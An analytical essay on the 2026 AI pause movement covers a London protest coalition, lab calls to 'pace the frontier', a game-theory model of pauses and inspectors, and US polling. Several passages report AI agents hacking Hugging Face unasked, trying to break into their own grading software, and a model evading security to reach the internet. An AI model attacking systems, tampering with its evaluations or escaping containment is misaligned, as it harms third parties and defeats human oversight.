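The crowd was as mixed as the organizers had hoped. Transformer's reporter met three picture-book authors and illustrators, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag that described AI as "the thief of everything." A musician wanted a licensing scheme for legitimate uses. A graduate in computational intelligence doubted that today's models could cause a catastrophe but still worried most about extinction. Many people mentioned data centers and water. The marchers the reporter asked had not followed that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so the invitation had apparently reached people who don't keep up with AI news.

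The speeches ranged even more widely. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction, and its organizing director, Irina Tavera, talked about autonomous weapons. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Another speaker warned that automation would require more fossil fuels and nuclear power, and according to Evans the crowd booed both. Outside Meta, the host asked people whether they trusted the technology companies with their jobs, data and children.

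PauseAI UK, whose protest the previous summer had drawn only a few dozen people, called the march a "great success of coalition building" between campaigners on AI ethics and on AI safety, two camps that had long been at odds. It said that the two main groups had turned out in equal numbers, but a marcher who looked at the online sign-ups guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters had outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. If that is right, most of the larger crowd came through Pull the Plug. PauseAI might still gain from the alliance. According to *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, nearly everyone at an American march came because they knew someone else who was going, so an ally's friendships may help PauseAI more than a broader slogan would.

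Phil Hazelden believes that superintelligence would kill everyone, and he wanted the treaty that the march officially called for. But he was unhappy that his presence also counted as support for everything else people said there. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), he estimated that about half of the placards carried PauseAI's messages. But he thought that speakers set the tone more than marchers do, and guessed that the other groups had chosen most of the speakers. He liked the chant "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!" but had no interest in "Stop the slop!" He expects AI to be good for humanity if it doesn't cause extinction, and he had no objection to nuclear-powered data centers. He said he might join another PauseAI protest, but probably not one held with a group he disliked.

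The assembly afterward gives a better idea of what this coalition could agree on. At Hazelden's table, three people worried mostly about extinction and three about other things, and their summary put extinction first in a long list of concerns. Another table reported that everyone there agreed on only one thing, that people should be able to hide the AI button in apps such as WhatsApp.

Another marcher, sayyesdono, had the opposite complaint in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, though both critics added to the turnout. Sayyesdono heard too much about AGI, thought talk of doom hyped the technology, and called it "the worst possible popular front."

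Hazelden said he would feel better about having gone if journalists reported a march about extinction. Some accounts were much vaguer. Real Media's *Pull the Plug* presented the march as a call for regulation. The volunteer for Extinction Rebellion UK wrote that the marchers wanted a pause, but described the feeling as "a collective intake of breath", which is far less specific than a call for auditors and a treaty. A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied to Hazelden that the march was meant for the public, journalists and politicians, and that the larger crowd had been worth diluting the message a little.

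PauseAI UK's march in November offers a rough comparison, because Anews names no other organizer. The marchers quoted in Yeni Şafak talked mainly about extinction, and one of them, Chris, treated even cybersecurity as a separate concern. This narrow message drew hundreds of marchers, which may be about as many as the coalition had, but news events helped it more. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, PauseAI's weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face, and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning.

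Pull the Plug also gained from those events. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender, joined after the hacking and Coxon's warning alarmed her about catastrophic risks. Sherman's theory is that everyday harms will lead people to fear catastrophe, but Emma feared catastrophe first and then joined a group that began with everyday harms.

### The objection from the right

The London coalition leaned left, which is less of a disadvantage under Britain's Labour government than it would be in Washington. Another reader of the article in Transformer objected that the kind of organizing it recommended could turn AI into a partisan issue, and that "a purely lefty movement is not going to move a right wing administration." The reader cited Republican Senator Mike Lee's attempt to sell public land, where opposition from Trump's own supporters had been crucial. The reader thought populists on the right would respond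 strongly to the risk of extinction, and to a future in which people live on government payments and can't improve their lives by working. But campaigners would have to make the case in conservative terms, without attaching it to left-wing causes.

This is a serious problem for the alliance in the United States, because a treaty needs the president's support. But it mainly affects the choice of allies. A pause movement that wants Republican votes may need conservative partners even more than left-wing ones. Humans First tried to include both until it dropped McCoy's left wing. The remaining group can reach Republican voters, but it opposes even a national moratorium on data centers. It would have to change its position before it could help win a treaty.

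## The case for a slowdown arranged by companies and governments

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other frontier AI developers backed part of the pause demand in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of a real risk that progress "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", according to 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

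The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the blogger Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase.

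The letter requested the means to slow down in case anyone ever needed them. In its endorsement, quoted in the same post, OpenAI placed that need "at some point in the future."

### Amodei's three steps

Seven weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down right away, for two reasons. First, AI's growing ability to build AI had drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to break into the software that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

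He thought a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack. Studying their risks, in his view, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good argument about laboratory research but a weaker one about treaties and inspections, which take years to set up and which governments could have started on in 2023.

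Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access an employee has so they could check its training methods and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some of this is "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

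Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the idea too, but thought research itself was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Musk's version would not address Amodei's main concern, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

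### The companies' own pauses

OpenAI had already stopped some of its work by then. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The next month, Altman talked to his staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) thought such a pause would be hard to agree on. Later in September, OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models after one of them got around security measures and reached the internet.

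Anthropic's delay came later, and Amodei says no incident prompted it. On 30 November he announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in Anthropic's internal systems.

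Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, quotes him and adds that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. Investors seemed unworried. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November, and its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of what the delay will cost.

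### Why neither company wants to stop alone

A simple game shows why these pauses are short and why Amodei put the evaluators first. Suppose there are only two companies, A and B, and each can pause or race. In the invented scores below, A's score comes first and higher is better.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma that Axios had in mind, both companies prefer a joint pause, with a payoff of 3 each, to a race, with a payoff of 1 each. But A does better by racing whether or not B pauses. If B pauses, racing gives A 4 instead of 3, and if B races, racing gives A 1 instead of 0. B is in the same position, so both race and end up with 1 each.

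A conditional pause is supposed to fix this, but a promise to pause doesn't change the scores if B can still train in secret. Suppose that evaluators inside B have a probability *p* of catching secret training, and that A would then start racing again, which leaves both with 1. B's average score from cheating is 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. An honest pause gives B 3, so B does better by pausing honestly if the evaluators would catch cheating more than one time in three. They also have to catch it early, because B keeps any lead it has built up by then.

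The scores also depend on how dangerous B's managers think the technology is. If they thought winning the race might kill everyone, including them, they might score a solo lead at 2 instead of 4. B would then prefer to pause as long as A did, and the same goes for A. Even without inspectors, each would pause if it thought the other more likely than not to do so. Campaigners who frighten executives about the technology can therefore help bring about a pause, as inspectors would.

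A pause is harder to keep when more companies are involved. If a company has five rivals and each is 90 percent likely to comply, independently of the others, the chance that all five comply is about 59 percent.

Outside evaluators have had a mixed start. METR began assessing Anthropic in the autumn, and in November it published a finding that AI help was making the company's models improve nearly twice as fast. But Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. At the start of December, Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* said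 it was unclear whether OpenAI's September pause was still in force.

### What the governments agreed to

President Trump refused to slow AI down. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said at the White House on 29 September, adding that there would probably be no second place. Someone who sees the contest this way places little value on a joint pause, so better inspections wouldn't change his choice.

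He did sign a voluntary accord that day with Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, the heads of Google and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. None of these layers limits how fast a company may build more capable models.

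Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump considered it "morally binding". When asked why the rules weren't tougher, he said the AI executives "love" America, The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* reports.

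On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". This may cause trouble for the pause movement, because if officials call today's chatbots super intelligence, a campaign to ban superintelligence can sound like a campaign to ban ChatGPT.

The United States and China also took steps in September toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and the White House encouraged further cooperation. A hotline doesn't restrict training in either country, but it could limit the damage from an accident, and it gives officials who may one day negotiate a treaty a reason to talk.

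Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps advanced chips from it, which makes further talks harder. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei hopes to gain a year or two from a slowdown, but he says the American lead over Chinese models is usually 6 to 12 months. A slowdown that long would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too or the chip controls held China back. Mowshowitz thinks the useful lead is larger, since catching up with American models is easier than pushing beyond them.

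### How pacing differs from a pause

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with principles for a federal law. The law would require companies to assess risks before training or using a new frontier model, and to submit to tests and embedded evaluators. The other two principles deal with speed. Companies could not use a much more capable model to help develop its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Regulators could also block the training or deployment of models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

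That last rule is closer to PauseAI's treaty than the word "pacing" suggests, because under both a company would need to show that a model was safe enough before going further. But PauseAI published a numerical limit, set at roughly the level of GPT-4. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei prefers to measure what a model can do instead of how much computing went into it, and he proposes no values. A capability threshold can remain effective as training methods become more efficient, which a computing limit can't, but someone still has to make the hardest decision, which is where to set the threshold.

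A larger difference is that PauseAI wants a halt by default, while Amodei writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." His reasons are that authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. PauseAI could answer the first with a treaty that included China, but no treaty would answer the other two. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it couldn't build AI safely, which leaves the judgment to Anthropic.

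OpenAI published a proposal a few hours after Amodei's. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far superintelligence may surpass people and to require proof of adequate safeguards before each new threshold. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman name nobody to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the limits. In terms of the game above, their proposal describes the joint pause but does not make a company that cheats more likely to be caught.

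### The reply from people who want a halt

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a stricter bill in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Sanders said that when you are racing toward a cliff, "you hit the brakes" rather than just ease off the gas.

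Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* includes some more technical objections. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thought the proposed waiting periods would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line" of full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody knows how to measure reliably how dangerous a future model would be, so regulators who judged models one at a time would give risky work "a stamp of approval." Their objection also applies to the second half of PauseAI's demand, because someone would have to judge when a halt could safely end. But under a halt, companies would not be training stronger models while waiting for better tests.

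Amodei's essay was the closest any of the companies had come to the promise that Stop the AI Race had been asking for, but the protest groups didn't treat it as a reason to stop protesting. Two months later, Stop the AI Race was marching for a treaty instead.

### Who writes the rules

Critics on the left and the right also object to who is making the proposal. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei about the danger of a commercial race, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares, and asks whether the industry should police itself. On the right, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that the auditors would come from a network of institutions tied to Anthropic, its investors and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long interested in AI safety. Brivael Le Pogam, a startup founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, thinks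 rules that only rich companies can afford to follow would let incumbents "close the club behind them".

Le Pogam's complaint doesn't fit Amodei's proposal well, because the law would apply only to frontier companies, including any startup that became one. The complaint about auditors deserves more attention. Even honest evaluators may miss things if they share a company's outlook, and their position is weaker if the company can choose or dismiss them. Under Amodei's proposal, government agencies or organizations they license would run the mandatory tests, which would help if the agencies had enough expert staff.

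The strongest evidence for the charge comes from Anthropic's lobbying. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with much of the November essay, but he says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now says a federal law should be a floor that states can build on, and promises to make passing his principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. Until then, the October draft is the better guide to what the company will accept.

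This gives the pause movement a second way to lose control of its demand, different from the one that worries Leicht. A data center moratorium would ban construction, while pacing addresses what the movement cares about, the training and internal use of frontier models, but lets both continue. Pacing is probably more likely than a moratorium to become federal law, though not while Trump resists any slowdown. It needs no alliance between the populist left and right, and some of the richest companies in the country say they want a version of it. A moderate in Congress who is nervous about AI could vote for audits and a waiting period and feel that the problem was being dealt with, which is how the nuclear freeze lost its urgency.

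However, the movement would gain more from this compromise than from a construction ban. A treaty would need inspectors who understand how AI companies work, agreed ways of measuring a model's abilities, and officials with the power to stop a training run. A strong version of Amodei's law would create all three, and a later government could use them to enforce a halt, but a weak version would mostly produce reports. By the end of November Congress had passed neither version, and Anthropic was due to decide for itself in January whether it had made enough progress to start training again.

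## What polls show about support for a pause

Congress is more likely to go beyond audits and waiting periods if its members think voters want more. Campaigners on every side cite polls as evidence, but the polls measure four different things: how people feel about AI, whether they want more regulation, whether they want a pause or a ban on superintelligence, and how much AI matters to them compared with other issues. Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules. Whether a poll finds that most want it to stop depends on the wording of the question, and there is little sign that many Americans put AI ahead of the cost of living.

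### Dislike of AI and support for regulation

From 27 February to 3 March 2026, NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters to rate their feelings toward a list of people, groups and other subjects. For AI, 26 percent were positive, 46 percent negative and 27 percent neutral. AI's net rating was slightly lower than that of ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, but fewer people felt very negative about AI (22 percent) than about ICE (47 percent), so comparing net ratings exaggerates how much people hate AI.

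Many people who distrust AI also use it. In the same poll, 57 percent of voters said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and 56 percent had used a tool such as ChatGPT in the past two or three months. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, taken from 9 to 13 October 2026, found that 57 percent said AI was bad for society, but only 49 percent said it was bad for them personally. A pause on training new models would let people keep the chatbots they already have, which probably makes it easier to support than a ban on AI in general.

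In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 63 percent of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right, 2 percent said it was too slow and 16 percent were unsure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults a similar question from 24 to 28 September, and 64 percent said AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

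Between those two polls, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with his warning about extinction. The figures don't show that these events made more people want AI to slow down. If anything, the comparison suggests that fewer people did, because Pew's 63 percent would have been 75 percent without the people who were unsure. A proper test would need the same pollster to ask the same question before and after. Events can also mobilize a minority without changing the average. PauseAI UK's surge of sign-ups in September was huge for a small campaign but would be too small to show up in a national poll.

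Support for regulation is just as broad. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,320 adult citizens from 16 June to 19 July, 68 percent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, rather than "too much" or about the right amount. That share was the same as in the spring (*Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, 2026). Two-thirds of adults in the October ABC poll also said the federal government wasn't doing enough.

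In AP-NORC's poll, about 8 in 10 adults also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The lower priority given to China should encourage the pause movement, since competition with China is Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down. Support for human control is less useful to the movement because Dario Amodei and PauseAI both want it, as would most people who oppose them both.

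### How wording changes support for a pause

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, has asked the most detailed poll questions about stopping advanced AI. For its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The description mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks. Respondents also read that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks of AI that matched human experts.

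When asked how superhuman AI should be developed, 30 percent of Americans polled said never, and 34 percent said only after someone had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. Both figures come from Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, whose publisher receives money from the institute. Together, the two groups form a 64 percent majority against building superhuman AI under present conditions, but a company could accurately report from the same answers that fewer than a third of Americans want to rule it out forever.

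The respondents answered a parallel question about "expert-level AI", which would match skilled human professionals across a wide range of tasks. Seventeen percent said never and 40 percent wanted a halt until it was proven safe and controllable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The majority shrank from 64 to 57 percent, and support for a permanent ban nearly halved, because the technology in the question was less extreme. PauseAI wants to stop AI well before it is superhuman, so the lower figure is the better guide to how many people share its position.

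The survey also asked people whether they supported each of several approaches to developing advanced AI. Sixty-four percent supported an "immediate pause" until the technology was proven safe, and 73 percent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37 percent of adults supported both, although a company can't develop something slowly while it has paused. Those respondents were probably expressing a general wish for caution and may not have a firm view on whether training should stop.

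CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September after the summer's hacking, reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most people in the poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. A majority supported something like PauseAI's demand when asked the institute's question, but that majority seems to disappear when people can choose a slowdown, which is closer to Amodei's pacing. The CBS result probably understates support for a temporary halt, though, because "stop" sounds more permanent than "pause until proven safe".

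Some poll wordings make caution sound as if it has no drawbacks. In an Axios Harris poll of 2,123 adults in May 2025, 77 percent wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). Hardly anyone wants a company to get AI wrong, so the result is weak evidence of support for a law that would delay a medical treatment or let a rival country catch up. A more demanding question would be whether people would still want a pause if China kept developing AI, similar to the one pollsters asked in the 1980s about a nuclear freeze that favored the Soviet Union.

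Support for slower development did hold steady when a pollster changed the wording of the question. The AI Policy Institute asked Americans a short and a more detailed version of a question about slowing AI down. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 72 percent preferred to slow it down both times, although the share who wanted to speed it up rose from 8 to 15 percent with the added detail.

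The Future of Life Institute also argues that people who know more about AI want stricter rules. Its survey included a quiz on what AI can do, and 79 percent of people with high scores called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of those with low scores. But respondents earned points for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who had followed the safety movement's warnings would therefore score higher, so the result is partly an artifact of the scoring. Among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46 percent supported unrestricted development, one of the highest shares of any group.

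Most people's knowledge of AI is patchy. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 59 percent of respondents said they understood the basics of how AI works. Asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, respondents answered 48 percent correctly on average. When people know so little about existing AI, their opinions about a hypothetical technology are likely to shift with a poll's wording.

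### How many pause supporters fear extinction

In the October ABC poll, one-third of adults said that the growth of AI brought a high risk of human extinction, about as many as saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier. More adults saw a high risk of each of the other dangers in The Pulse of NH's account. Nearly three-quarters saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, and 54 percent that economic inequality would grow.

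If one-third of Americans see a high risk of extinction and nearly two-thirds support an immediate pause, around half of the pause's supporters must have another reason or think a smaller risk justifies it. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from polls taken a year apart with different methods, but it suggests that the pause movement needs people who don't share its leaders' main fear to reach a majority.

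In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 66 percent of respondents called human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. The same share said this about losing control over AI systems, and 65 percent about the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology. These scores are so close that people seem to have been rejecting the whole prospect, though the institute treats extinction as one of the top objections. Another 23 percent called extinction a bad reason not to build the technology. Some of them presumably thought it wouldn't happen, and others may have misread a confusing question.

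### Opposition to data centers

From 2 to 18 March 2026, Gallup (2026) asked 1,000 adults by telephone whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI. Seventy-one percent of respondents were opposed, including 48 percent of all respondents who were strongly opposed, and 27 percent were in favor. Only 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. However, Gallup asked the data center question in its annual survey on the environment, after asking how much people worried about the environmental impact of AI data centers. Thinking about pollution and water first may have made people more likely to oppose a data center.

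Annenberg found 61 percent opposed to a local data center in June and July, up 12 points in four months. Its spring figure was therefore about 49 percent, much lower than the 71 percent Gallup found at about the same time. The difference may come from the answer choices, since Annenberg's other questions let people say they were neutral or unsure. The increase within Annenberg's own surveys is therefore better evidence than a comparison between pollsters.

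Other polls later in the year point in the same direction. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) found that support for a local data center fell from a little under half to close to 20 percent in the six months to June. Also in June, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 people found that only one in three approved of the fast pace of data center construction, according to Volcovici and Lange. In a mid-August poll of 2,045 registered voters for Heatmap, 75 percent opposed a data center near their community. Only 4 percent strongly supported one, down from 13 percent a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

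Most Americans oppose building new data centers anywhere in the country, not just near their homes. In the ABC poll, 72 percent opposed a data center in their own community and 66 percent opposed new ones anywhere in the United States. This gives the campaign for a national moratorium more potential support than its critics might expect. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* cites an Economist/YouGov poll in which 48 percent called new data centers bad for the country and 22 percent called them good.

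But people can oppose data centers without having any opinion about AI. RealClearPolling also cites Gallup's finding that half of people concerned about local construction mentioned the drain on resources, with 18 percent naming water. In the ABC poll, the share opposed to a local data center was 15 points higher than the share who thought AI was bad for society, so at least about one American in seven opposes a local data center without thinking AI is bad for society.

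The Annenberg Public Policy Center's results are the most direct evidence on whether data center fights turn people against AI more generally. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in four months, but the share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years was 42 percent in the spring and 39 percent in the summer, a difference too small to count as a change. The share who wanted more regulation stayed at 68 percent. Annenberg concluded that the shift in opinion was concentrated on the data centers themselves. This counts against the hope that local fights will lead people to worry about AI itself, though four months is a short time, and the interviews ended on 19 July, before OpenAI found that its own agents were behind the Hugging Face attack.

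### Differences by party, sex and age

Democrats are more worried than Republicans about AI on almost every question, but the size of the gap varies. The Pulse of NH reported these percentages for each group from the October ABC poll.

| Opinion | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for society | 63 | 58 | 47 |
| The federal government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 80 | 66 | 54 |
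| AI's growth brings a high risk of human extinction | 40 | 34 | 24 |
| Oppose a new data center in their community | 81 | 76 | 58 |

The 26-point gap on regulation probably overstates how much the parties disagree. A Republican who says the federal government isn't doing enough is criticizing Trump's administration, and 80 percent of the Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approve of how he handles AI. Rutgers asked about regulation without mentioning the government's performance and found that 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated. Its July survey of 5,154 adults didn't use a random sample, so the exact figures are less reliable than ABC's, but the gap was much smaller, at 5 points.

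Some evidence suggests that the parties are moving apart on the pace of AI. At the end of May, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76 and 54 percent. The pollsters used different samples and questions, which might explain the wider gap. If the shift is real, Trump's resistance to a slowdown is the obvious explanation, and the pause would be becoming a partisan issue, as feared, without any left-wing organizing.

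Neither party has won over the people who worry about AI. In the ABC poll, 26 percent trusted Democrats more on the issue, 19 percent trusted Republicans more, and about half trusted neither. An NBC poll in March had found the parties almost level. NBC's Republican pollster, Bill McInturff, called the issue "up for grabs", according to The Greek Courier (2026), a blog that republished a report on the results.

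Women are more skeptical of AI than men are. In NBC's poll, negative views of AI exceeded positive ones by 41 points among women aged 18 to 49, while men over 50 were slightly positive on balance. In Gallup's poll, 76 percent of women and 68 percent of men opposed a local data center. The gap was much wider for a local nuclear plant, which 67 percent of women and 38 percent of men opposed. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, an immediate pause was among the three most popular approaches for women, people without a college degree and people on low incomes, but not for men.

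Young adults now think worst of AI in general, but older people were more cautious in the 2025 polls on slowing or stopping it. Gallup (2026) found that 47 percent of people aged 18 to 29 say AI does more harm than good, up from 36 percent in 2025 and 27 percent in 2024. In the ABC poll, 65 percent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and older. In the Axios Harris poll, by contrast, 91 percent of baby boomers but only 63 percent of millennials wanted companies to go slowly. The Future of Life Institute found that people who wanted superhuman AI to go ahead under current conditions were younger than average, and 66 percent of them were men.

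One explanation is that young people's views soured between the polls, as Gallup's figures suggest. Another is that the questions cover different things. A 22-year-old may resent AI for its effect on entry-level jobs and still find the idea of superhuman AI exciting. AP-NORC's September poll favors the first explanation, because it found more concern about the speed of development among people under 30 than among those 60 and older.

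### How much voters care

In its March 2026 poll, NBC News gave voters a list of nine issues and asked which was the most important facing the country. Inflation and threats to democracy tied for first with 26 percent each. AI wasn't on the list, and only 1 percent of voters used the option to name another issue. A list steers people toward the answers on it, so this result understates how many cared about AI. Still, if many voters had considered AI the most important issue, more than 1 percent would probably have said so.

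The November exit poll, in which 56 percent gave AI and data centers a crucial or major role in their choice, is weak evidence that voters had come to care much more. News reports disagree on whether the figure came from NBC or CNBC, whose polls are easy to confuse (NBC's March questionnaire prints some earlier CNBC results for comparison). The figure also doesn't separate supporters from opponents, since someone who voted for a candidate because he promised to build data centers would give the same answer as someone who voted against him for that reason. And the question combined AI with data centers, so the answers don't show how many people were thinking about the technology and how many about their electricity bills.

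The Marquette ranking of issues in Wisconsin is still the better guide, but it measured how much people cared about data centers. A pause on frontier AI presumably matters to fewer voters, because it wouldn't change anything where they live.

Many people also doubt that anyone can stop the technology. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 67 percent expected companies to develop superhuman AI, and only 23 percent thought that the government or technical obstacles would prevent it. Since 64 percent supported an immediate pause, a good number of people must want a pause without expecting one to succeed. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press about its September poll, worries most about losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *The Terminator*, in which machines try to wipe out humanity. "I really don't have anything I can do to control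 it," he said.

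## Which arguments move people to act

A movement has to turn worry like the Minnesota truck driver's into letters, meetings and marches. Those who hope for an alliance and those who predict a takeover both assume that talk of extinction won't move many people to act. John Sherman therefore wants to start with children, jobs and data centers, while Leicht expects the people who care about those issues to take charge. If extinction warnings did move many people to act, the pause movement would have less need of allies and less reason to fear a takeover by them.

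### The Social Change Lab trial

The most direct test is a randomized trial that Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. According to the Lab's account in Truthout, the trial compared 11 arguments, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterward.

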